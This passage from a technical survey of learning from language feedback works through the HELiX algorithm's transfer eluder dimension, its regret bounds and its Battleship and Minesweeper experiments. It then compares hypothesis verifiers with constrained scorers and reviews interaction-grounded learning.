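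$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{o\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}\big[\ell(a_i,o,\eta)\big]-\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big)\le\epsilon^2
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad |r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|\le\epsilon.$$

The left side measures how badly $\eta$ fits the feedback that $\eta'$ would produce. The term $\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}$ is the lowest average loss any hypothesis can reach on that feedback, which was 0.21 for the coin with squared error. Subtracting it removes the part of the loss that is only noise. If the implication holds, the earlier feedback determines the reward of $a$ to within $\epsilon$. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no action depends on its predecessors, for some tolerance of at least $\epsilon$. The ordinary eluder dimension has the same form but uses squared differences in reward on the left side.

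For the lock, Xu and colleagues define the loss as the share of digits on which feedback and hypothesis conflict, and they give the dimension as 1. Their definition, read literally, gives $L$, because the sequence may use a tolerance close to 1, and a one-digit conflict then has to recur several times before it counts. The dimension would be 1 if any conflict gave a loss of 1. Both values are far smaller than $2^L$, so their claim of an exponential speed-up still holds.

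The dimension falls as feedback becomes more explicit. In another of their examples, the learner must find a hidden sequence of five reasoning steps, each with ten options. The dimension is on the order of 100,000 if the feedback only indicates whether the whole sequence is right, 50 if it locates the first mistake, and 5 if it also corrects that mistake.

A problem can be easy even when its dimension is large. If the feedback identifies the best action without revealing the other rewards, the dimension can be unbounded even though the learner needs only one round. The ordinary eluder dimension is also a worst-case measure over the whole set of models. Bakhtiari (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, shows that standard analyses based on it cannot produce regret bounds that adapt to easy problems, and obtains better bounds by measuring the dimension only near the true model.

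*RetroAgent* (2026) stores lessons from an agent's past attempts and adapts the transfer eluder dimension to count how many policies the agent must try before those lessons resolve its uncertainty. The argument holds only if the lessons reveal the differences that matter for reward, and lessons an agent writes for itself may not do that.

### How HELiX chooses an action

Xu and colleagues call their algorithm HELiX, short for Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration. It repeats a short cycle. First, it keeps only the hypotheses whose average loss is close to the lowest:

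$$\frac1t\sum_{i}\ell(A_i,O_i,\eta)-\min_{\eta'\in\mathcal{H}}\frac1t\sum_{i}\ell(A_i,O_i,\eta')\le\tau_t,$$

where $\tau_t$ is a threshold that allows for noise. If some action is best under every surviving hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it finds the highest reward that any survivor assigns to any action, and takes that action. The last rule is known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the optimistic hypothesis is right, the action earns a high reward. If it is wrong, informative feedback will tend to expose it.

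Suppose HELiX is summarising the farm story and has four hypotheses, invented for this example, about what the reader wants. Each row gives the rewards under one hypothesis.

| A good summary… | Plot only | Plot and motive | Plot, motive and setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| lists only the events | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| covers the events and the motive | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| explains the motive above all | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
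| also describes the setting | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

No summary is best in every row, so HELiX picks the one that could score 1.0 and writes about plot, motive and setting. The reader replies that it was good to learn why the woman sells, but that the description of the farm is a distraction. This feedback conflicts with the top and bottom rows, so HELiX eliminates them. The two remaining rows have different scores for the plot-and-motive summary, but it is the highest-scoring summary in both, so HELiX writes it from then on. If the second row is true, the total regret is 0.2.

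Following the most optimistic hypothesis alone would have led to the same choice in the second round. The separate check for an action that is best under every remaining hypothesis matters when the most optimistic one has several equally good actions, only some of which are best under the others. Once an action is best under every remaining hypothesis, it stays so, because later rounds can only remove hypotheses.

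### The general regret bound

For any number of rounds $T$, Xu and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\le\tilde O\Big(T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d}\Big).$$

Here $d$ is the transfer eluder dimension, $N$ is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can distinguish, and $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem lists only the assumptions about the reward map and the verifier, but its proof also assumes that the feedback is unbiased.

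Enlarging the set of hypotheses adds little regret. Going from a thousand distinguishable hypotheses to a million raises $(\log N)^{1/4}$ by only 19%. The number of rounds matters more. The average regret per round shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, whereas a learner whose total regret grows like the usual $\sqrt{T}$ needs four times as many. The rate is slower because the analysis assumes almost nothing about the loss beyond its range. Chance alone can push the true hypothesis's total loss above its rivals' by an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$, so the elimination rule must tolerate a gap of that size. With a better-behaved loss, such as squared error, the regret returns to the $\sqrt{T}$ rate.

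The bound's constants are large too. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret over $T$ rounds cannot exceed $T$. With a dimension of 1 and a million distinguishable hypotheses, the full version of the bound falls below $T$ only after about 12,500 rounds. The theorem shows that HELiX eventually learns, but not how well it does in a 20-turn game.

Errors in the verifier or the reward map also add up over rounds. If the computed rewards can be off by $\delta$, the regret bound grows by $2\delta$ per round. If the true hypothesis can have an average loss up to $\Delta$ above the minimum, the extra regret per round is of order $\sqrt{\Delta}$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 in the verifier could add around 0.1 to the regret per round, and more feedback of the same kind would not reduce it.

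### Battleship and Minesweeper

The LLM version of HELiX keeps the decision rule but replaces the elimination step. The model reads the history of actions and feedback, then proposes three hypotheses, each with a matching action. It then rates every action under every hypothesis from 0 to 1. If one action has the top score under all three hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest score under any hypothesis.

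This procedure never computes $\ell(a,o,\eta)$, although the theory treats the verifier as an explicit function. Xu and colleagues instead assume that a capable model will propose only hypotheses that fit the history it has just read, which makes verification an implicit part of generating text.

The hypotheses and scores have also changed. In one published Battleship example, the hypothesis is that a two-cell ship might lie in one corner, and the suggested shot is A5. The model is prompted to score how well each move aligns with this hypothesis, and it gives A5 1.0, E5 0.3 and E2 0.1. These scores measure agreement with a plan more than they measure expected reward. The hypothesis also seems wrong about the game, since the paper describes ships of five, four and three cells.

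The experiments used Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, a model from 2024. In Battleship, the agent had 20 turns to sink three hidden ships and learned after each shot whether it had hit one. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover every safe square. Both games had a hidden score. In Battleship, for example, a hit that did not sink a ship earned 0.5. The main baseline used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes one line of reasoning and then acts on it. Another baseline added random exploratory moves, half the time at first and almost never after the tenth turn.

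HELiX collected more reward than plain chain-of-thought prompting in both games. The best variant also prompted for some random moves and, to break ties, subtracted their average score under each hypothesis. This favours specific hypotheses over vague ones such as "fire anywhere", under which every move scores well. The 2025 version of the paper also reported an advantage on Wordle, a word-guessing game, with feedback that identified only the first wrong letter.

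HELiX needed much more computation:

| Method | Battleship tokens | Minesweeper tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought baseline | 698,873 | 553,389 |
| HELiX | 2,812,856 (4.02 times) | 2,064,156 (3.73 times) |
| HELiX without the agreement check | 3,151,173 (4.51 times) | 2,538,838 (4.59 times) |

The experiment did not give the baseline a similar amount of computation, for example by sampling several moves and voting, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. It probably does not explain all of it, because the variant without the agreement check used even more tokens than the best variant and still collected less reward.

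Xu and colleagues also checked one consequence of the unbiased-feedback assumption. They went through ten Battleship games by hand and found that the true hypothesis was among the three candidates at about 96% of steps. This is encouraging with so few candidates, but it is a weak test of the assumption, because a vague hypothesis is more likely to count as true and the check does not compare the losses of different hypotheses. In the theoretical algorithm, a discarded hypothesis never returns, so the true one must survive every turn, which is harder than being present at most steps. If each step independently had a 4% chance of discarding it, it would survive all 20 turns only 44% of the time. The LLM version proposes new hypotheses every turn, so it can recover the true one after losing it.

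No run gave the same feedback to a reward model, or to a function that scores an action together with its feedback, so the experiments do not test whether a verifier loss is better than a score. They do provide evidence that weighing several hypotheses helps an agent explore.

### Checking requirements one at a time

*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) comes closer to testing an explicit verifier. Its method, TRACE, treats a hypothesis as a set of requirements, such as "a comedy from the 1990s". It adds one candidate requirement at a time, produces several outputs that meet the enlarged set, and checks whether the feedback contradicts it. TRACE drops a candidate after any contradiction and accepts one that survives a fixed number of tests.

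The check is in effect a verifier loss with two values. It has to distinguish replies that contradict a requirement from replies that don't mention it. If TRACE is testing "from the 1980s", the reply "I wanted something from the 90s" contradicts the requirement, while "I wanted a comedy" only suggests another requirement to test. Repeated tests are necessary because a single reply may not mention the problem. If each reply exposes a wrong requirement with probability 0.3, the requirement passes five tests 17% of the time and 15 tests 0.5% of the time.

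On a film recommendation task, with at most 20 outputs, TRACE succeeded in 73% of runs, compared with at most 42% for methods that prompt a model with the same feedback. Part of this lead comes from the task's ready-made list of possible requirements. A comparison with a method that accepts every requirement extracted from feedback at once isolates the effect of testing. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the extracted requirements with wrong ones, TRACE still succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 8% for the other method.

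TRACE also shows that a model can find the right hypothesis but fail to act on it. On 50 travel-planning requests, TRACE with the small model Qwen3-4B accepted all of the true requirements 84% of the time, but the resulting plans passed every check in only 16% of cases. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 86% and 90%. HELiX relies on the assumption that the model can find the best action under a given hypothesis.

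The verifier may be the weakest part. For the film task, Li and colleagues tested a version of TRACE that picks candidate requirements at random. When they replaced its rule-based contradiction check with a language model, the share of runs that found an acceptable recommendation within the budget fell from 57% to 21%. The rules work because the task has a fixed list of years and genres. Nobody has such rules for open-ended criticism like the reader's complaint about the farm summary, so a language model would have to do the checking.

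## When scoring an action together with its feedback is enough

Deciding whether a hypothesis fits a reader's complaint can be hard for a language model. Rating the summary given the complaint may be easier, and the function $g(a,o)$ requires only that rating. Xu and colleagues call such a function a special case of their framework if it is suitably related to the reward. In the case they work out, the hypothesis verifier has no advantage over the scorer.

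### The constraint

A constrained scorer is a known function $g$ that gives each action and its feedback a score between 0 and 1, and satisfies

$$r_\eta(a)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim f_\eta(a)}\big[g(a,o)\big]\quad\text{for every action } a \text{ and hypothesis } \eta.$$

The learner does not know which hypothesis is true, so the condition must hold under every one. When complaints score 0.4 and praise scores 0.8, the farm summary must be worth 0.6 if half of all readers would praise it, and 0.76 if nine in ten would.

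A learner with such a function can do without hypotheses. It can try each action several times, average the scores and keep the action with the highest average. Policy training also works, because the average update is the same as with the true reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\,o\sim f^*(a)}\big[g(a,o)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r^*(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\big].$$

Both sides are the simplest policy-gradient update, using $g$ as the reward on the left and the true reward on the right. The scores are noisier than the true reward, so training may need more samples, but they do not change which policy training moves toward.

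### From scorer to verifier loss

Xu and colleagues turn the scorer into a hypothesis verifier by comparing each score with the reward that a hypothesis predicts:

$$\ell(a,o,\eta)=\big(g(a,o)-r_\eta(a)\big)^2.$$

Let $\eta$ be the true hypothesis and $\eta'$ a rival. Adding and subtracting $r_\eta(a)$ inside the square splits the rival's average loss into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g-r_{\eta'})^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(g-r_\eta)^2\big]+2(r_\eta-r_{\eta'})\,\mathbb{E}\big[g-r_\eta\big]+(r_\eta-r_{\eta'})^2.$$

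The constraint makes the middle term zero. What remains is the variance of the score plus the squared difference between the two rewards, which is the usual split of mean squared error into variance and squared bias. The true hypothesis has an average loss equal to the variance, and no rival can go lower. Subtracting this minimum leaves the excess loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim f_\eta(a)}\big[\ell(a,o,\eta')\big]-\ell^{\min}_\eta(a)=\big(r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)\big)^2.$$

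In the farm example, a complaint scores 0.4 and praise scores 0.8. They are equally likely and the true reward is 0.6, so the variance is 0.04. A hypothesis that assigns the summary a reward of 0.9 has a loss of 0.25 on a complaint and 0.01 on praise, which averages 0.13. Subtracting the variance leaves an excess loss of 0.09, the square of the hypothesis's 0.3 error.

This loss meets a condition that the 2025 paper calls "reward-informative" and the later version calls *discriminative*. Feedback is discriminative if, for some constant $C$,

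$$\big(r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)\big)^2\le C\Big(\mathbb{E}_{o\sim f_\eta(a)}\big[\ell(a,o,\eta')\big]-\ell^{\min}_\eta(a)\Big)$$

for every action and rival. If two hypotheses disagree about an action's reward, the feedback on that action must therefore tend to expose the wrong one. Xu and colleagues prove less than this for the squared loss, because their proof compares the reward difference with the whole average loss, which includes the variance. The split above supplies the missing step and shows that the condition holds with $C=1$.

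Ordinary reward feedback is discriminative, but preference labels and demonstrations generally are not, because they show which response is better but not how good it is.

### The same difficulty as learning from rewards

Xu and colleagues prove that discriminative feedback never makes their measure of difficulty larger than the one for learning from rewards:

$$\dim_{TE}(\mathcal{H},C\ell,\epsilon)\le\dim_E(\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{H}},\epsilon).$$

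The left side is the transfer eluder dimension, with the loss multiplied by $C$. The right side is the ordinary eluder dimension of $\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{H}}$, the set of reward functions that the hypotheses define.

For the squared loss, the two sides are equal. The definition of the transfer eluder dimension adds up excess losses over earlier actions, and each excess loss is now a squared difference in reward. This substitution produces the ordinary eluder dimension, so

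$$\dim_{TE}(\mathcal{H},\ell,\epsilon)=\dim_E(\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{H}},\epsilon).$$

The paper states only the inequality. The equality follows from the exact formula for the excess loss.

It holds because this loss depends on a hypothesis only through its rewards. One hypothesis might predict complaints about missing motives and another complaints about length, but if they assign the same rewards, every piece of feedback gives them the same loss. Minimising the total loss is then least-squares regression on the scores. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes how to build UCB ("upper confidence bound"), the standard optimistic algorithm, from least squares when the learner sees rewards. With the squared loss, HELiX is essentially this algorithm plus a check for agreement among the surviving hypotheses.

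### A faster guarantee

The constraint also improves the regret bound. Before Xu and colleagues specify the loss, their bound is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\le 1+\frac1T+\min\{d,T\}+2\sqrt{3\,d\,\beta_T\,T},$$

where $d$ is the transfer eluder dimension and $\beta_T$ is how far a hypothesis's total loss may exceed the lowest total before HELiX discards it. For a general loss, this tolerance grows like $\sqrt T$, which gives the $T^{3/4}$ rate.

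Squared error needs a much smaller tolerance. Let $\xi$ be the noise in a score and $D$ the amount by which a rival overestimates the reward. In one round, the rival's loss exceeds that of the true hypothesis by

$$(\xi-D)^2-\xi^2=D^2-2\xi D.$$

When the two hypotheses agree about the reward, $D$ is zero and the noise cancels. When they disagree, the true hypothesis gains $D^2$ on average. Let $S$ be the sum of these gains over many rounds. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, its total effect has standard deviation $2\sigma\sqrt S$. If the noise goes against the true hypothesis by $z$ standard deviations, that hypothesis has a lead of $S-2\sigma z\sqrt S$, which is never below $-\sigma^2z^2$. For the farm summary, $\sigma=0.2$, so noise three standard deviations against the true hypothesis would put it at most 0.36 behind, however many rounds had passed. The tolerance needs to be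 larger than this only by logarithmic factors, to cover many rivals and many rounds.

The resulting bound is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\le\tilde O\big(\sqrt{T\,d\,\log N}\big),$$

where $N$ is again roughly the number of hypotheses that the loss can distinguish. The theorem assumes that extreme noise is rare, which is always true of scores between 0 and 1. *A Short Note on the Relationship of Information Gain and Eluder Dimension* (2021) gives a bound of the same form for UCB with observed rewards. A learner with a constrained scorer therefore has the same measure of difficulty and the same rate as one that sees rewards.

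At $T=10{,}000$, $T^{3/4}$ is 1,000 and $\sqrt T$ is 100, so the average regret per round would be 0.1 under the slower rate and 0.01 under the faster one, ignoring other factors. Including those factors narrows the gap, because the faster bound depends more strongly on $\log N$. With a million distinguishable hypotheses, the faster bound is about a fifth of the slower one rather than a tenth.

Xu and colleagues do not prove that the slower rate is the best possible for a general loss. For comparison, in partial monitoring the learner knows how actions produce signals. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) classifies almost all such games with two outcomes and a finite number of actions by their best achievable regret, which is zero or grows like $\sqrt T$, $T^{2/3}$ or $T$, up to logarithmic factors.

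Later work extended the classification to all finite games. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains that regret grows as $\sqrt T$ if the learner can get useful information without taking clearly bad actions, and as $T^{2/3}$ if it must take such actions. If no action reveals which option is best, regret grows in proportion to $T$.

Some slowdown is therefore unavoidable when feedback is indirect. But $T^{3/4}$ is not one of the four rates, so HELiX's general bound can probably be improved for finite games with known signals. At 10,000 rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is about 464. A constrained scorer avoids these slower rates because the feedback on each action is enough to estimate that action's reward.

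### What the constraint throws away

Matching a learner that sees rewards is a modest achievement if the rewards carry little information, as when the task is to find a hidden sequence of reasoning steps. Suppose there are $L$ steps with $|\mathcal S|$ options each, and a reward only for getting every step right. Xu and colleagues bound the transfer eluder dimension for four kinds of feedback, using a tolerance below $1/2L$. The last column shows the values of their formulas for ten steps with two options each, ignoring constants.

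| Feedback | Type | Order of the dimension | Ten steps, two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | Reward | $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^L$ | 1,024 |
| Position of the first mistake | Explanation | $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert L$ | 20 |
| Correction of the first mistake | Suggestion | $L$ | 10 |
| All the correct steps | Demonstration | 1 | 1 |

A learner that gets only the reward may have to try the possible sequences one by one. If it knows where the first mistake is, it can solve the problem one step at a time, but it still has to search the options at each step. A correction removes that search, and a demonstration gives the whole answer.

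A constrained scorer reduces all four kinds of feedback to the reward. The feedback in this example has no noise, so the score must always equal the reward. Every wrong attempt is worth 0, so $g$ must return 0 whether the feedback places the first mistake at step two or step nine, and even when it contains the full solution. The constraint guarantees that $g$ measures the right quantity, but it also prevents the score from carrying information about how to improve.

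### Guessing ten bits

A score can keep some of what the constraint discards. Suppose the combination lock now has a hidden string of ten binary digits (bits). Only the exact string earns the reward of 1, but the feedback marks each bit as right or wrong.

Under the constraint, the score is 1 for the hidden string and 0 for the other 1,023, so the learner may need 1,024 tries. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, reports that the best possible strategy takes $(1{,}024+1)/2=512.5$ tries on average. Trying the strings in random order without repeats achieves this average.

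If the score is instead the share of correct bits, a guess with seven correct bits scores 0.7 although its reward is 0, which breaks the constraint. The hidden string is still the only one that scores 1, so the best answer has not changed. The learner can start with any string and change each bit in turn, keeping each change that raises the score. It will try the hidden string within 11 tries, the first guess plus one for each of the ten bits. *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (Doerr and Lengler, 2015) shows that for this the learner only needs to know which of two guesses scored higher, not the scores themselves. For long strings, strategies that make full use of the scores need even fewer tries, on the order of $n/\log n$ for $n$ bits.

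A learner with a hypothesis verifier can use the marks on individual bits, so it needs at most two tries.

Dropping the constraint thus reduces the maximum number of tries from 1,024 to 11, without a hypothesis verifier. Replacing the count with marks on individual bits accounts only for the remaining reduction, from 11 to 2.

Even the last step strictly needs only a number. Doerr describes a score that weights the bits 1, 2, 4 and so on, and adds up the weights of the correct ones. No two sets of correct bits have the same total. A total of 5 can come only from 4 + 1, so the first and third bits are right and the rest are wrong. Dividing by 1,023, the sum of the weights for ten bits, keeps the score between 0 and 1.

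| Signal after each guess | Meets the constraint? | Average information from a random first guess | Tries that always suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the whole string, otherwise 0 | Yes | 0.01 bits | 1,024 |
| Share of bits correct | No | 2.7 bits | 11 |
| Weighted share, with known weights | No | 10 bits | 2 |
| A mark on each bit, read by a verifier | Not a score | 10 bits | 2 |

The third column measures information in bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so identifying one string among 1,024 takes ten bits. An all-or-nothing score carries very little information because the learner can nearly always predict that it will be 0.

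The weighted score shows that a number can carry all the feedback if the learner knows how to read it, so the difference between a scorer and a verifier is not simply one of numbers versus words. To read the score, the learner has to work out which hidden string would have produced it, which means testing hypotheses against feedback. If the learner doesn't know which bit has which weight, the total no longer identifies the correct bits, and changing one bit at a time again takes up to 11 tries. Nobody has a similar way to encode open-ended criticism of a summary as a number, so a verifier's advantage there would come from being able to interpret the words.

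Doerr also gives a theorem that explains why relaxing the constraint can help a search. If a learner can compute one score from another, and both have the same best answers, the search is at least as hard with the computed score. The all-or-nothing reward is 1 exactly when the share of correct bits is 1, so a learner can always work out the reward from the share, but not always the share from the reward.

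### Why the constraint still matters in policy training

Having the same best answer is enough for a learner that searches until it finds that answer. It isn't enough for the KL-penalised objective used in RLHF, whose solution depends on every score. Suppose the reference model gives all 1,024 strings the same probability and $\beta=0.1$. With the all-or-nothing reward, the hidden string gets a weight of $e^{10}$ and each of the others a weight of 1, so the best policy writes the hidden string with probability

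$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+1{,}023}\approx 95.6\%.$$

If the score is the share of correct bits, each correct bit multiplies a string's weight by $e$. The best policy gets each bit right independently with probability $e/(1+e)\approx 73\%$, and all ten with probability $0.731^{10}\approx 4.4\%$. This score makes the search almost a hundred times shorter, but the resulting policy is wrong under the true reward about 96% of the time.

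A smaller $\beta$ would reduce this problem, and a developer could train on partial credit first and switch to the true reward later. But the example shows why the constraint matters. Scores that reward partial progress, such as the share of unit tests passed or a weighted rubric, give the policy more to learn from but also change what it is learning to do, even when the scorer makes no mistakes.

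### When no constrained scorer exists

Some feedback identifies the best action without showing how good any action is. Suppose a reader responds to every summary by saying that the best one would cover the plot and the woman's motive. That summary is best under two hypotheses, but the plot-only summary has a value of 0.2 under one and 0.7 under the other. The feedback on the plot-only summary is the same under both, so the average of $g$ must be too. That average cannot equal both 0.2 and 0.7, so no constrained scorer exists.

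The task is still easy, because the learner can follow the advice from the second round onwards, but its transfer eluder dimension is infinite. The dimension measures how long a sequence of actions can continue while the next reward remains uncertain. This feedback never settles whether the plot-only summary is worth 0.2 or 0.7, however often the learner repeats it, so a sequence made up entirely of plot-only summaries can continue forever. The ordinary eluder dimension behaves differently, because a learner that sees rewards can settle the question by trying the summary.

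The demonstration in the table of feedback types also reveals the best answer, but its dimension is 1 because only one sequence in that problem has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. Knowing the best sequence therefore determines every reward. Xu and colleagues note that the dimension becomes unbounded without the binary rewards and the unique best action.

HELiX handles the easy task with its agreement check, which chooses the summary with the motive because that summary is best or tied for best under every hypothesis that still fits the feedback. Optimism alone could keep choosing the plot-only summary, because one hypothesis that fits the reader's advice values both summaries at 1.0.

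A constrained scorer can also be impossible when the feedback does determine the reward. Suppose an editor will publish a summary only if two randomly chosen readers both approve. If a share $p$ of all readers approve, the reward is $p^2$, but the learner hears from only one reader per round. The constraint would require

$$p\,g(\text{approval})+(1-p)\,g(\text{complaint})=p^2$$

for every possible $p$. At $p=0$ and $p=1$, this forces scores of 0 for a complaint and 1 for approval. At $p=0.5$ the average score is then 0.5, while the reward is 0.25. A verifier can still test candidate values of $p$ by comparing them with the readers' responses, and its squared error satisfies the discriminative condition with $C=4$. Discriminative feedback is therefore a broader category than feedback with a constrained scorer. But a verifier is not essential here either. Scoring approval as 1 and complaints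 as 0 breaks the constraint but still ranks summaries correctly, because a higher $p$ always means a higher $p^2$.

The ordinary eluder dimension can also greatly overstate how hard a problem is. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* states that UCB's regret can be exponentially larger than the best possible. In the ten-bit task with all-or-nothing reward, suppose the learner could also take ten extra actions, each worth 0.1 if a particular bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Taking all ten would reveal the string. An optimistic learner would not take them, because some untested string might be worth 1 and no extra action can be worth more than 0.1. It would keep guessing strings for up to 1,024 rounds.

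Xu and colleagues suggest replacing their measure with a version of the decision-estimation coefficient, which weighs the regret of an action against the information it provides. However, the existing algorithm for this coefficient cannot be run directly with language models. Finding a measure that both gives a lower bound on regret and leads to a practical algorithm is still an open problem.

### What a richer verifier costs

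The slower $T^{3/4}$ guarantee matters less when the feedback removes most of the search. Let $d_S$ be the dimension with a constrained scorer and $d_V$ the dimension with a richer verifier. Ignoring constants and assuming the same number of hypotheses, the verifier's bound is lower as long as

$$T<\Big(\frac{d_S}{d_V}\Big)^2\log N.$$

In the ten-bit task, $d_S$ is 1,023 and $\log N$ is about 6.9. If $d_V$ is 1, the value Xu and colleagues give, the verifier has the smaller bound for about 7 million rounds. If $d_V$ is 10, which follows from a literal reading of their definition, the verifier has the smaller bound for about 70,000 rounds. The actual advantage is permanent, because a learner that reads the marks makes at most one wrong guess.

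Rich feedback does not always lead to the slower rate either. In the ten-bit task, the loss is the share of marks that a hypothesis gets wrong. If some marks were randomly wrong, the noise would cancel on every bit where two hypotheses agree, as it does with squared error. The slower rate applies when the learner has almost no information about the loss, as when a prompted language model rates conflict on a scale from 0 to 1.

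Testing hypotheses can also take a lot of computation, which regret does not measure. Doerr gives the example of finding the largest group of nodes in a network that are all connected to one another. With $n$ nodes, $n(n-1)/2+1$ tries are enough, because the learner can test every pair for a connection and then work out the answer, but working it out may take exponential time. HELiX likewise has to compare all surviving hypotheses and find the best action under each, while a learner that averages scores only has to keep a running average for each action.

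Bias is a more serious problem because more data does not remove it. A language model's misreadings do lasting harm if they are systematic and so don't cancel out on average. For example, a reader who writes that a summary is "mostly accurate, but" lacks something may be politely rejecting it. A verifier that always treats this phrase as approval will keep favouring the hypothesis that motives don't matter.

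Suppose such errors can raise the true hypothesis's average loss by up to $\Delta$ above the minimum. After $T$ rounds its total loss may be too high by $\Delta T$, so the tolerance $\beta_T$ has to grow by at least that much to keep it. Putting $\Delta T$ into the general bound adds about

$$2\sqrt{3\,d\,\Delta}$$

to the regret per round. With $\Delta=0.01$ and a dimension of 1, this is 0.35, or about 3,500 over 10,000 rounds. With a dimension of 10 it is more than 1, and the guarantee is then empty, because the regret in one round can never exceed 1. The learner could keep the smaller tolerance, but it would then risk discarding the true hypothesis for good.

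A scorer can be biased too, and a language model that misreads polite complaints will probably do so in either role. If the average of $g$ is wrong by up to $b$, the squared loss has a bias of up to $b^2$, so a scorer that is off by 0.1 corresponds to $\Delta=0.01$. But a learner that averages the scores for each action has a better long-run guarantee. It may overrate its chosen action by up to $b$ and underrate the best one by up to $b$, so it eventually loses at most $2b$ per round, or 0.2 in this example, whatever the dimension. It also doesn't need a set of hypotheses that includes the true one, or a way to compute rewards from them. However, it has to try every action, which is feasible for a handful of summaries but not for every summary a language model could write.

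## Learning the scoring function when rewards are never seen

A constrained scorer is useful only if someone already knows how to turn the feedback into a number. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that never sees a reward and must work out what the feedback means while it looks for the best actions. It gives examples like a smart speaker that may have to learn how one person shows pleasure or annoyance, and a prosthetic arm that may receive only a recording of its user's brain activity.

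In each round of interaction-grounded learning (IGL), the learner receives a context $x$, such as a prompt or a user, and picks one of $K$ actions. The environment draws a hidden reward of 0 or 1 and returns feedback $o$. The learner must use these records to learn a *decoder* $\psi$, which serves as $g$ by estimating the reward from the feedback. It then trains a policy on the decoder's output.

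### A decoder and its mirror image

Suppose a reader answers every summary of the farm story with one of two invented words, "zim" or "tol". The learner tries five summaries many times each. The reader answers "zim" 90% of the time to the summary that explains the motive, and 10% of the time to each of the other four. If "zim" means approval, the motive summary is worth 0.9 and the others 0.1. If "zim" is a complaint, these values are reversed. Both interpretations predict the same replies, so more data can't show which is right, and a learner that picks the wrong one will write one of the worst summaries.

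*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) describes this symmetry and a second obstacle. If the feedback only repeats the context and the action, it gives the learner no new information. A perfect decoder still exists if the reward depends only on the context and action, but the learner cannot find it. IGL therefore needs one assumption about what the feedback depends on and another that separates good from bad.

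| Besides the reward, feedback may depend on | The decoder takes in | Choices between a decoder and its mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (2021) | Feedback | One |
| The action (2022) | Feedback and action | One for each action |
| The context (2024) | Feedback and context | One for each context |
| The context and the final state (2026) | Feedback, context and final state | One for each pair of context and final state |

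The 2021 assumption is the strongest. The 2022 and 2024 assumptions relax it in different directions, so neither is weaker than the other.

### Feedback that depends only on the reward

Under the 2021 assumption, everyone approves in the same way and complains in the same way, whatever the context or action. The learner cannot simply maximise the decoded reward, because a decoder that always returns 1 would win. It instead compares its policy $\pi$ with a policy $\pi_{\text{bad}}$ that is known to do badly, such as random choice. If $V(\pi)$ is a policy's true average reward and $V(\pi,\psi)$ its average decoded reward, then

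$$V(\pi,\psi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi)=\big(V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\big(\mathbb{E}[\psi(o)\mid r=1]-\mathbb{E}[\psi(o)\mid r=0]\big).$$

The product is positive both for a good policy with the right decoder and for a terrible policy with the reversed decoder. If "zim" means approval, random choice among the five summaries earns 0.26. The best policy with the right decoder scores 0.9 − 0.26 = 0.64, and the worst policy with the reversed decoder scores 0.26 − 0.1 = 0.16, so maximising the difference picks the right pair. If four of the five summaries were good, it would pick the wrong pair. With two summaries, worth 0.9 and 0.1, the pairs tie at 0.4. The method therefore works only if random actions fail often enough.

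Xie and colleagues tested the algorithm on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The learner guessed the digit, then received an image of a 1 if the guess was right or a 0 if it was wrong. After 60,000 random guesses, its policy was 82.2% accurate. A learner given the true rewards reached 85.6%, and one trained on the correct labels reached 90.6%. The online version of the algorithm has regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

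Sorting the feedback images into two groups would also have solved this task, but not every task. Suppose a right guess produces an image of one particular digit and a wrong guess produces one of the other nine at random. Under random guessing, every digit makes up a tenth of the feedback, whichever one means success. The learner can identify the success digit only by checking which guesses, for which images, produced each digit.

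Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, turn the 2021 assumption itself into a training objective:

$$\min_\psi\; I(o;\,x,a\mid r_\psi)-\lambda\, I(x,a;\,r_\psi).$$

Here $r_\psi$ is the decoded reward, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term is zero if the feedback reveals nothing more about the context and action once the decoded reward is known. The second makes the decoder less sensitive to noise. Swapping 0 and 1 leaves both terms unchanged, so a decoder and its mirror image again score equally well. The researchers keep whichever one gives the random policy an average decoded reward below 0.5.

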